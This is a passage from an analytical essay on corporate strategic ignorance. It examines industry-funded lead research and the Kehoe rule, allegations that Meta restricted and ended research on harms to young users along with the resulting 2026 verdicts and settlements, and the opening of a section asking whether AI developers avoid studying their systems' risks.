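Robert Kehoe, a University of Cincinnati physician whom GM had hired the year before to investigate hazards in its plants, gave the reply that shaped the next four decades. He promised that if anyone showed "an actual danger to the public," then "the distribution of gasoline with lead in it will be discontinued from that moment." But he said people should not throw something so useful "into the discard on the basis of opinion." Under this principle, known as the Kehoe rule, a company may sell a product until somebody proves that it does harm.

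The rule has a reasonable defense. In 1925 nobody had evidence that exhaust from leaded gasoline had hurt a member of the public. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify a health commissioner banning it. Lead also reduced engine knocking, which limited fuel efficiency, and many people expected oil to run out, so a ban would have had drawbacks. A society that banned whatever experts feared would lose many harmless and useful products.

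The opposite rule also has a serious flaw. Touart, a doctor who had treated the Bayway workers, wanted the government to withhold leaded gasoline until somebody had "conclusively shown that it is not poisonous," but no study can prove that a product never harms anyone. J. F. Cole made this point in a 1975 defense of leaded gasoline, objecting that people who demanded proof of safety never defined "proof." He admitted that scientists did not know about effects they could not yet measure, but he thought this justified more research, not strict limits.

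Kehoe's promise mattered only if someone competent looked for the harm. He did not say who would pay for the research, how long it should last, how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Nriagu reports Loeb's analysis that if leaded gasoline turned out to be harmless, the companies would have been right to sell it. If it was harmful, proving that would take many years, during which the companies would collect the profits and the public would bear the risk. The companies therefore stood to gain either way, and to gain more if nobody studied the harm.

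The conference did more than Kehoe to make the rule workable. It asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, pay for their investigation entirely with public money, and bring the results back to a public conference that included labor representatives. The deadline was the weak point, since the experts were to report by January 1 if possible.

### What the experts doubted in private

Some scientists who publicly defended leaded gasoline were less sure in private. Emery Hayhurst, an industrial hygienist with the Ohio Department of Health and a paid consultant to Ethyl, had written an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* supporting the claim of "complete safety" for the public. At the conference he argued that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. A week earlier, he had written to a government official that he could "quite agree" with a colleague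 who thought the only way to control the hazard was to stop the public from using the fuel. But he feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions.

Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote to the same official that he was "convinced that there is some hazard." He thought "unprejudiced persons" should study garages and filling stations over time, and he asked the official to keep his remarks confidential.

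These letters are strong evidence of suspicion, but neither man ran a company, and believing in "some hazard" is weaker than thinking that serious harm to the public is highly probable. Flinn said he was confused about whether there was a real public hazard. A lawyer could use the letters to argue that Ethyl's consultants were aware of a risk, but the letters do not prove willful blindness by anyone at the company.

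Industry leaders also told the public that they had no alternative. In April 1925 Midgley said that, so far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" that could produce these results. But in 1921 he had driven a car to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30% alcohol, praised alcohol's "tremendous advantages," and said that it ran without knocking. His 1925 statement was false as worded. He may have meant that nothing else was affordable, since he had estimated in 1921 that alcohol made from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon and that benzene from coal could meet only about 20% of fuel demand.

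At the conference Charles Kettering, who ran GM's research, acknowledged that alcohol and other compounds prevented knocking, but he claimed that they would not work for the great volume of ordinary gasoline. Kovarik rejects even the generous interpretation that the two men didn't know of alternatives, and their own papers support him on that. Whether the alternatives were practical is more debatable. A misleading statement about alternatives suggests that the speaker wanted to keep people from asking whether the risk was necessary, though it doesn't prove that he knew about harm.

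### A short study of a slow poison

The committee compared five groups of workers, 252 people in all:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 |

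The drivers in the leaded group had used the fuel for about two years. The researchers found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious signs of lead poisoning. On January 17, 1926, Howell, Chesney and colleagues told Cumming in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline if regulations controlled its distribution and use.

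This study could have detected severe poisoning in working adults, but not effects that take ten years to appear or effects on children, since it included none. It also took place when relatively few cars used the fuel. The committee knew the study was limited and warned that wider use might create "conditions very different from those studied," and that small amounts of stored lead might eventually cause poisoning or chronic disease in susceptible people. It urged Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue the investigation.

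The Public Health Service never carried out the follow-up. Many newspapers reported that the committee had declared leaded gasoline safe, and sales resumed in June 1926. Ten years later the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticizing Ethyl's gasoline, declaring it "entirely safe" for motorists and the public despite the lack of evidence.

### Kehoe's comparison groups

For the next four decades, industry funded nearly all American research on the effects of lead, much of it under Kehoe. Ethyl, DuPont and GM gave $130,000 to set up the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe directed the laboratory and was also Ethyl's medical director. The university paid him one dollar a year, and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary. He told the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead.

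Kehoe argued that lead is a natural part of the human body, that the body gets rid of about as much as it takes in, that lead does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it. His argument depended heavily on the first claim, which rested on two comparison groups.

Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, explains how Kehoe's first comparison group misled him. Kehoe measured lead in Dayton workers who handled tetraethyl lead and in men at the same plant who did not. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that some lead was normal. But the men he treated as unexposed worked in a plant that made tetraethyl lead. After critics pointed this out, Kehoe studied farmers in a village outside Mexico City, far from traffic and industry. He took the lead in their bodies as confirmation, although they cooked and ate from pottery that contained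 lead. He measured the lead in their dishes but dismissed its importance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with no artificial exposure have 1 unit of lead in their bodies, the villagers have 20 and American drivers have 25. The drivers look only slightly above normal when compared with the villagers, but both groups carry at least 20 times as much lead as people with no artificial exposure. If 20 units cause illness, the villagers will also be ill more often than unexposed people, and comparing the two groups will hide most of the harm.

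The Mexican study could show that people absorb lead from sources other than gasoline, but not that lead in the body was natural. Even a natural level would not necessarily be harmless.

While trying to measure the age of the earth, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered that scientists had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In a 1965 paper, he made this argument and estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, and that city air contained about 2,000 times as much lead as preindustrial air. His later measurements of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed that most of the lead in recent layers came from human activity.

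Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended that the journal publish the paper so that experts could refute it. He accepted that humans had changed the amounts of many minerals in their bodies and thought that people seemed able to adapt to lead. He wrote this in a letter to an editor, not in public testimony, which suggests that he believed it. His view by then looks more like motivated belief than strategic ignorance, because he had seen the evidence and explained it away.

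Patterson also went beyond his evidence when he said that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult." His measurements showed that people carried far more lead than their ancestors, but not how much illness it caused. Later studies of children largely supported him.

### From not knowing to disputing the findings

Three of the four questions for judging an insider have different answers in different decades:

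| Period | Was there a suspicion? | Was there an affordable way to find out? | What did the companies do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | Yes. Scientists had warned them, and workers had died. | Partly. They could measure dust and test drivers, but slow effects would take years to appear. | They sold the product before testing it and obtained a veto over the government's study. |
| 1930s | Fainter. The committee's warning was on record, but few people repeated it. | Yes. They could compare city and country people as traffic grew. | They paid for Kehoe's research, which relied on contaminated comparison groups. |
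| 1940s and 1950s | Stronger for children, after a 1943 study of lead poisoning. | Yes. Researchers could follow children as well as workers. | They kept paying for research that focused on adults and on thresholds. |
| 1960s | Strong, after Patterson's paper. | Yes. Others had begun to do the work. | Kehoe disputed Patterson's findings. |
| 1970s and 1980s | Others had reported harm. | Other researchers had looked. | They sued to block regulation and challenged the studies. |

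Comparing lead levels in city and country people did not require Patterson's clean laboratory. Kehoe was already measuring lead in blood, and in 1966 Patterson cited blood levels of 0.17 parts per million for people in cities and 0.11 for people outside them.

By 1943, the lead industry had begun to shift from not knowing about harm to disputing it. That year the physician Randolph Byers found behavior problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered him research money to quiet him and threatened to sue when he refused. This dispute concerned lead poisoning in general, not gasoline. For gasoline, the clearest turning point is 1965. After Patterson's paper that year, the companies could no longer say that nobody had shown large-scale contamination, only that he was wrong.

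Disputing a new finding is a normal part of science, so the critics should be judged on whether they answered the evidence. In U.S. Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe testified that the amount of lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War. Needleman explains that the earlier measurements included more samples from industrial sites, which may account for the decline. Patterson told the senators that figures from a national monitoring network, printed on the back of the same page Kehoe had used, showed an increase. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning, Kehoe answered, "I don't think that many people would be as certain as I am."

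According to a letter Patterson wrote to Needleman in 1992, visitors from Ethyl also tried to "buy me out" with research funding. Patterson wrote that he then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that trustees of his institute pressed his department chairman to fire him. This is one side's recollection more than 25 years later. If accurate, it is evidence of an attempt to suppress findings, which is closer to concealing a risk than to choosing not to learn about it.

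In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to gradually reduce the lead in gasoline, and Ethyl and DuPont sued. They argued that lead in the air had poisoned nobody and that the effects researchers had found at low doses were not harmful. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's rule, holding that the Clean Air Act allowed regulators to act before anyone had proved actual harm. That ended the Kehoe rule for leaded gasoline. Besides the health concerns, lead was being reduced because carmakers were adopting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in gasoline fell by 50%, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

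The fourth question, whether the companies would have looked if the answer could not have hurt them, is harder to answer. After 1926 Ethyl adopted the committee's safety measures, which protected workers without threatening sales. It did not arrange an independent study of the public's health, which might have ended the business if the result was bad. The companies may have feared what such a study would find. But workers had visibly died and members of the public had not, so the companies could also have been acting on the danger they could see.

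Needleman recalls asking a DuPont representative over dinner in the 1970s why the company had not developed a safer additive. The man replied that DuPont's economists expected gasoline sales to level off, so the company would not invest $100 million in research. The story is hearsay from an opponent, both men had been drinking wine, and it concerns replacing the additive, not testing it. If accurate, it shows that DuPont was weighing profits while publicly arguing about science.

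### Three ideas about how ignorance lasts

The historian Robert Proctor, who made the term "agnotology" (the study of ignorance) widely known, distinguishes three kinds of ignorance that can explain why a question stays unanswered. The first is the starting point, before anyone has found out. The second comes from choosing what to study, because attention to one subject leaves others neglected. The third is a deliberate strategy, in which someone creates or maintains doubt for a purpose.

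All three kinds of ignorance appear in this case. In 1922 nobody knew what small amounts of lead from exhaust would do to a child over many years. The committee studied working men and so left out children, perhaps without anyone intending to. Ethyl's veto over the Bureau of Mines is the best example of ignorance as a strategy.

The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term "strategic unknowns" for ignorance that people find useful, for instance to avoid responsibility. Officials can benefit from it as well as companies: the Public Health Service could avoid a long study and a fight with a powerful industry as long as nobody had shown that the public was in danger. Sociologists including Scott Frickel and David Hess study "undone science," research that outside groups think worthwhile but that nobody funds or completes. The follow-up that the committee requested in 1926 fits this description,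 except that the government's own experts asked for it.

Accounts like these can be criticized for inferring intent from benefit. Ethyl profited because nobody did the follow-up, but that does not show that Ethyl prevented it. Research goes unfunded for many reasons, and almost any gap in knowledge benefits someone. The concept of undone science avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to have intended the gap. A claim that ignorance was strategic does require intent, so it needs evidence of what someone asked for, refused or feared.

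### What historians know about intent, and what they infer

Some claims about intent go further than the documents, but the contracts and letters are direct evidence that the companies sought control over publication, that officials deliberately avoided the word "lead," that Midgley had no data when he gave his assurance, and that consultants privately doubted what they supported in public.

Kovarik writes of "deliberate miscalculations" of the lead that cars released. The committee relied on an Ethyl laboratory test which suggested that about 70% of the lead stayed in the engine and half of the rest ended up in the crankcase oil, so only 15% would have reached the street. From this, committee member Reid Hunt made a "very tentative" estimate that the air would contain 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic meter. By the 1960s city air contained more than 1 microgram, at least 50 times as much,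 but traffic had also grown enormously, so the difference doesn't measure how wrong the estimate was in 1925. Kovarik argues that an engine stores lead only at first, and that the researcher "must have known" this. He may be right, but he is inferring what the researcher knew.

Nriagu calls the suspension of sales in 1925 a "masterful public relations exercise" and writes that the industry's side then "engineered" the conference to justify continued use. But in Rosner and Markowitz's account, the public health leader Haven Emerson urged Cumming to hold a conference and worried that people who expected to profit were delaying it. The two accounts also differ on when sales stopped. Nriagu gives May 5, before the conference, which fits a company trying to get ahead of its critics. Rosner and Markowitz place the announcement at the end of the conference, which looks more like a concession. An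 investigator should settle such a date before drawing conclusions about motive.

Rosner and Markowitz are more cautious about the committee. They think its scientists could not separate their science from the demands of an economy built around the car, and so agreed to a short study that could not answer the long-term question. This explanation does not require bad faith. One member, C.-E. A. Winslow, wanted the report to state that the time limit had made a more extensive study impossible.

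The most important gap in the record is who decided not to continue the committee's work. Nriagu writes that the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice to leave further research to the industry, citing a study that Kehoe wrote for Ethyl in 1928. There Kehoe explains that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, "it was thought" that the studies should continue at industry's expense, under the supervision of the Public Health Service. Kehoe describes a decision already made and does not say who made it. He may have proposed the arrangement, or officials may have welcomed the chance to save money. To show that the industry blocked the study, a historian would need a letter or minutes from 1926 or 1927 recording who asked for the change.

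## Meta and the dispute over its research on young users

The dispute over Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is still going on, whereas historians of leaded gasoline could read the companies' own letters and study decisions made decades earlier. Most of what the public knows about Meta's research on young users comes from former employees who criticize the company and from lawyers who have sued it, and Meta says both misrepresent it. Anyone judging the case has to distinguish allegations from Meta's replies and from what a judge or jury has decided.

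Meta did study teenagers before 2021. School districts suing Meta and other platforms describe that research in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in their federal case. According to the brief, Meta surveyed 30,000 Instagram users twice in 2019, and teenagers reported significantly more bad experiences than adults in 11 of 18 categories. In another survey, one teenager in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. The public learned of these results only in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research to Congress and the press. The more recent allegations concern Meta's reaction to the leak.

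### What six researchers alleged

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers went public with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 9. Both had worked on Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets, whose users meet as avatars in a simulated space, so much of what they saw firsthand concerns VR rather than Instagram. Both say the same practices existed across the company.

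*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) says that after Haugen's leak, Meta gave each researcher working on safety or youth a legal partner, who had to approve plans, data and reports at every stage. By his account, the company controlled researchers' topics, questions and methods, stopped studies under way, softened or deleted findings, and had recordings and notes destroyed. He also says that Meta made outside contractors keep reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

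His most specific example is a survey of VR users from his early days on the team. In it, 44% of users reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Afterward, he says, Meta removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He recalls that when he objected, a company lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

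Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, says she was the first researcher Meta assigned to study whether its VR software was safe for children. She was assigned in 2022, eight years after Meta bought the headset business. She says the company told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing, and she felt that pressing the matter would put her job at risk. She told senators she could not say what percentage of children in VR were harmed, because Meta had not let her do the research.

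The other declarations include allegations about body image, which ten senators summarized in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025). Researchers reportedly could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or how they felt about their bodies. When researchers asked why, legal staff cited "regulatory concerns" and the risk to Meta's reputation. The senators called this "willful blindness," but they were summarizing one side's evidence, and the phrase is a criticism, not a legal finding.

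Sattizahn also describes research in Germany, where Meta had resumed selling headsets in 2022. He understood that the company wanted to show that the headsets were safe for German users. When the researchers learned that adults or other users had asked underage children for nude photos and sex acts, he says, Meta demanded that he erase the evidence.

### Meta's reply

Meta says that the researchers' evidence was "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative." Its other replies appear, along with his rebuttals, in Sattizahn's *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, his written answers to senators after the hearing. The company says that:

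- it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022;
- it never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13;
- privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent;
- its lawyers do not edit results.

The 180 studies are good evidence that Meta did not stop doing safety research, but their number doesn't show what they omitted. Sattizahn says that the six researchers did many of the studies themselves, under the restrictions they describe. To learn what the studies left out, an investigator would need the questionnaires as the researchers first wrote them and the proposals that Meta turned down. The senators asked the company for those proposals, its reasons for rejecting them, and the names of the people who decided.

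Meta and Sattizahn disagree about what privacy law required. He says that his team interviewed no children under 13, collected nothing that could identify a child, and had a mother's consent to discuss what had happened to her child. It would help to know exactly what Meta deleted. Privacy law could explain erasing a recording that named a child, but it could hardly explain also deleting a note that strangers had propositioned children in VR, because such a note identifies nobody.

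Lawyers can also have innocent reasons to review research. One internal slide quoted in the school districts' brief reads, "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls." The slide was based on a survey, and girls' reports that Instagram made them feel worse cannot establish that it did. A lawyer who asked for more careful wording would have been correcting a real mistake. Removing a question from a survey is harder to defend on these grounds, because it prevents the company from getting the answer.

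### Project Mercury

The best-known study in the dispute predates the leak. In late 2019, Meta designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using the apps as usual. Researchers would combine surveys with records of app and phone use to measure well-being, political polarization, news consumption and daily social life. Meta's researchers thought this design was much better than those of outside studies.

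If researchers only compared heavy users with light users, they could not tell whether Facebook made people unhappy or unhappy people used Facebook more. Choosing at random who quits avoids this problem, because the two groups should start out about equally happy. A later difference must then come from having quit, or from knowing that one has.

Meta first ran a pilot in which, according to the school districts' brief, an internal document reported that people who stopped using Facebook for a week had "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison." The brief does not give the number of participants or identify any of them as teenagers, so the pilot is evidence about Facebook users in general and only indirect evidence about young ones.

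Both sides agree that Meta then ended the study, but they disagree about why. The districts say Meta was disappointed by the result and dismissed it by claiming that negative press coverage had biased the participants. They quote Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, asking whether it was "really possible to claim that the effect is all due to media conditioning/perception." A staff member wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison." Another worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept bad results quiet and they leaked.

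Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the pilot failed to overcome "expectation effects." People who quit Facebook know they have quit, and if they have read that Facebook is bad for them, they may report feeling better for that reason alone. Stone said Meta designed the study to overcome this problem and used the pilot to test whether its efforts worked. "Unfortunately, they did not," he wrote in a statement quoted by LegalReader. "And that is the reason this study did not continue." In Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), he also accuses the plaintiffs of using "cherry-picked quotes." The documents behind those quotes were not public when the districts filed their brief.

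Stone is describing a real problem, since people who quit Facebook know they have quit. Researchers can partly check for it by asking people beforehand what they expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the people who quit improved by an average of 1 point on a 10-point mood scale. If those who expected to feel better improved by 2 points and the others not at all, expectations may explain the result. If both groups improved by 1 point, expectations explain little of it. The first pattern would still be ambiguous, because the people who expected to feel better without Facebook may be the ones it was making miserable.

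The flaw in the pilot is a good reason to distrust its result, but not to stop the research. Researchers run pilots to find such problems, and they usually fix the design and try again, though perhaps no redesign would have solved this one. Three kinds of document would make Meta's explanation more convincing: a written standard for judging the pilot, set before the results arrived; an analysis showing how expectations affected the answers; and records of other studies that Meta abandoned for the same flaw even though their results were favorable. If managers raised the objection only after seeing the result, and never raised it against favorable results, the plaintiffs' explanation becomes more likely.

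In December 2020 a senator asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if greater use of its platform among teenage girls had any correlation with increased signs of depression. The company answered "No," and gave the same answer about anxiety. The districts call this a lie, citing the pilot among other evidence. The pilot doesn't prove that, because it did not examine whether teenage girls who used Facebook more were more depressed. But the senator had asked what Facebook could find out, and finding a correlation requires only a survey and records of use, which the company had planned to combine in Project Mercury. Its answer is hard to defend unless the company meant that nobody had done the calculation.

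### Not asking, stopping early and hiding

The table applies the four questions for judging an insider to six episodes. The accounts of the actions in the fourth column come from the researchers or the districts, except for the end of Project Mercury, which nobody disputes.

| Episode | Was there a suspicion? | Was there an affordable way to find out? | What did Meta do? | Would it have looked if the answer were harmless? | Kind of conduct |
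|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' body image | Yes. Earlier surveys had raised it. | Yes. Add questions to surveys. | Barred the questions. | Probably, if staff cited reputation as a reason. | Not asking |
| Emotional harm in VR | Yes. Its own survey had just found it. | Yes. Keep the questions. | Removed them. | Probably, if it called the answers "risky." | Not asking |
| Children under 13 | Yes. Users and staff reported many. | Partly. Age checks cost money and privacy. | Declined some ways of looking and used others. | Disputed. | Not asking, in part |
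| Project Mercury | Yes, after the pilot. | Probably. Redesign the study. | Ended it. | Disputed. | Stopping early |
| Interviews in Germany | Meta already had the answer. | Not applicable | Ordered deletion. | Not applicable | Hiding |
| 2019 surveys of teenagers | Meta already had the answer. | Not applicable | Kept them private until the leak. | Not applicable | Hiding |

Only declining to ask a question or stopping research early can count as strategic ignorance. If Sattizahn is right about Germany, Meta instead concealed what it already knew. Keeping research private is not wrong in itself, since companies rarely publish their internal surveys. It becomes serious if the company should have warned people or if it told them something the research contradicted.

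The episode about emotional harm in VR belongs in two categories. Removing the questions kept Meta from learning whether the harm was continuing or getting worse. But Meta had already learned from the earlier survey that women reported such harm, and Sattizahn says the company told him not to write that the harm was specific to Meta. In a case for willful blindness, a strong earlier finding is good evidence that Meta thought harm highly probable, and removing the questions looks like a deliberate action to avoid confirming it. But the stronger the finding, the closer Meta was to already knowing, so a prosecutor might do better to argue that it knew.

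The lawyer's remark that "we have to do it" suggests that someone other than the lawyer or the researcher had made the decision. Anyone alleging willful blindness would have to find that person, whom Sattizahn did not identify in his testimony.

Meta's approach to children under 13 is the hardest to classify. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from these children. Meta doesn't allow them on Facebook or Instagram, but many give a false age. Savage says that acknowledging underage users in VR would oblige Meta to remove them and so lower the numbers it reports to shareholders. Savage also says that Meta "purposefully avoided gathering that data." According to an internal 2020 document cited by the districts, leaders had decided not to build a classifier to estimate which accounts belonged to children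 under 13.

The evidence on the other side is substantial. In June 2026 the federal judge in a related case listed several ways in which Meta looked for underage users, such as reviewing reports from other users, suspending accounts whose owners changed their birth date to one under 13, and linking accounts that belonged to the same child. According to the districts' own evidence, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, opposed asking existing users for their age because he considered it intrusive, and that objection may have been sincere.

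Meta knows that some of its accounts belong to children, as FedEx in Judge Kleinfeld's example knows that some of its packages contain drugs, but neither knows which ones. The comparison fails if Meta had an easy way to tell. The districts say that after Arkansas passed a law requiring age verification, Meta built a tool that was "ready for launch," then paused it when the law changed. This suggests that, by then, technical difficulty was not the obstacle. It doesn't prove that Meta feared finding out which accounts belonged to children, because verifying ages also annoys adults and drives some of them away.

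The researchers stress what Meta prevented them from learning, while the districts mostly argue that it knew. The districts' brief has a section on the "knowledge and willful blindness" of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, but the matching section on Meta refers only to knowledge. It describes a good deal of research after the 2021 leak, including a study that followed 4,000 American teenagers through a school year and a survey of 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries. The school-year study went ahead in 2023 only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute about it. In that study, 37% of the teenagers reported low attentiveness to their use of Instagram, which the study's researchers took to include unintended or habitual use.

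The two accusations can both be true, because Meta may have known about one harm while avoiding the facts about another. Meta can no longer plausibly plead ignorance, at least about compulsive use. Zuckerberg answered "Yes" under oath when a lawyer asked him whether Meta knew that "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

### What two juries decided in March 2026

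On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties after about a day of deliberation. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury found violations of the state's child exploitation laws. Thubron's *Meta settles a lawsuit that said it addicted students* reports that the jury also held Meta liable for misleading the public about safety.

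The next day a Los Angeles jury decided a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman, whom the court papers call KGM. She said that using YouTube and Instagram from a young age had become an addiction and contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. By a majority and not unanimously, the jurors found that:

- Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their platforms, and this had harmed her;
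- the companies were aware that their platforms could have adverse effects on minors, but had not adequately warned users;
- they had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud."

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share is 70%, or $4.2 million.

The reported findings do not include a finding that Meta chose not to learn about a risk. The finding about warnings is closer to the opposite, because it treats the companies as aware of the danger. Accounts differ on how much they knew. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that executives knew the apps were addictive by design, which is a stronger claim than that they knew the apps "could" have adverse effects. The exact wording of the questions on the verdict form matters here, and a news summary is not a reliable guide to it.

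The finding of malice may be more compatible with strategic ignorance. Under California law, malice can include a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company that knew of a probable danger and refused to investigate might meet that description, but so might one that investigated thoroughly and kept quiet. The jurors did not have to say which they had in mind.

For this reason, the Los Angeles verdict neither confirms nor refutes the researchers' testimony. It shows that a company's internal research can help persuade a jury, a lesson that AI companies may also draw. Meta denies that it harmed the plaintiff. A spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app."

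On June 9 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The findings may not stand, because Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

### The federal cases

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, is overseeing the school districts' lawsuits. In February 2026 her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) let the first, from Breathitt County, Kentucky, go forward. The district has about 1,600 students and wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year program to counteract the harm it attributed to social media. The trial was set for June 15, but YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled, and then Meta did too, on terms it did not disclose. About 1,200 other districts had cases pending when Meta settled, so a jury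 may yet consider Project Mercury.

The same judge oversaw a lawsuit that 29 states brought against Meta in 2023, accusing it of deceiving the public about the dangers of its platforms. Meta argued that its statements were not knowingly false, because the science of social media addiction was uncertain and the states had no evidence that the speakers knew otherwise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in June, left the deception claims for trial. The judge did not find that Meta had deceived anyone, because at that stage a court asks only whether a jury could reasonably side with the party opposing the motion, here the states.

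The judge decided that Meta had not followed the notice and parental consent requirements of the children's privacy law, but she left open whether it was required to. Meta says it was not.

The trial began in August, and Mosseri had started to testify when the two sides settled on August 26. *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the agreement covers 47 states and came before Zuckerberg was expected to testify. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years but denies the allegations, and the jury never reached a verdict.

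According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta must also hire an outside auditor, who will have broad access to its information and may speak to the states' attorneys general. If that access extends to rejected research proposals and first drafts of surveys, the auditor could check the six researchers' allegations.

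## Do AI companies avoid learning about the risks of their systems?

Companies that train AI models now face a choice like the one Meta faced over its young users. They can study the harms their products cause, knowing that a lawyer may one day read the results to a jury, or they can choose not to study them. Critics reasonably suspect that companies often choose not to, but the public evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about leaded gasoline or Meta.

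Among AI companies, frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, bear the most responsibility for learning about the risks of their systems. They decide which evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) to run, and they usually see the results first.

### Too little compared with what?

People who say that AI companies "underinvest" in learning about risk rarely say what the right amount would be. Almost any company does too little research by the standard of what would be best for everyone, for the reasons that Wagner gives.

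The company's own suspicions matter more for judging its motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its staff think a new chatbot has a 1% chance of doing $2 billion of harm. A $5 million study would let the company prevent half of that harm. The study's expected benefit to everyone combined is $10 million, twice its cost, so a decision to skip it needs an explanation.

If the staff sincerely put the chance at 0.1%, the study would seem worth only $1 million, and skipping it would be reasonable. Outsiders who thought the risk was higher could fairly say the company had done too little research, but nobody there would have avoided learning about the risk.

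It also helps to know what the company spends on other research. Suppose it says the $5 million study is too expensive, but in the same month spends $5 million to learn which tone of voice keeps subscribers. It could evidently afford the study, but it may have decided against it out of indifference to other people's safety rather than fear of the answer.

Counts of safety researchers or papers aren't enough to show whether a company avoids learning about risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and that only about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers only one kind of safety work. It shows that people left, but not which questions went unasked afterward.

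*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2022 study of 100 prominent AI papers, of which 2% mentioned any negative potential of the technology. But researchers writing about faster training may have no particular reason to discuss harm, and the study predates today's chatbots. Any such share also depends on what counts as safety research, since some work, such as stopping a chatbot from flattering its users, makes it both safer and better. A more useful figure would compare the staff, money and computing time a company spends on finding out whom it harms with what it spends on finding out what customers like.

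### What developers say they fear

Developers suspect that their technology is dangerous. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, said developers thought that what they were building "could cause human extinction." He gave commercial pressure as one reason they carry on.

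Companies going public have a reason to list even remote dangers, because shareholders will find it harder to complain later about a risk they read about beforehand. Anthropic's list is unusually long, though, at 93 of 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX's list takes up 38 of more than 250 pages.

A general fear of catastrophe is a poor basis for accusing someone of willful blindness. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% does not think it highly probable, and Simons found that courts have applied the doctrine to facts that already exist, not to results that may follow. A prosecutor would need a narrower case, such as an executive who thought it highly probable that a model was encouraging suicidal users and deliberately avoided confirming it.

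Anthropic also warned investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." A developer in that position would be unable to learn the risk rather than choosing not to, like the peanut butter manager when no laboratory can test her jars in time. Releasing the product anyway might still be reckless.

### Why it might pay not to look

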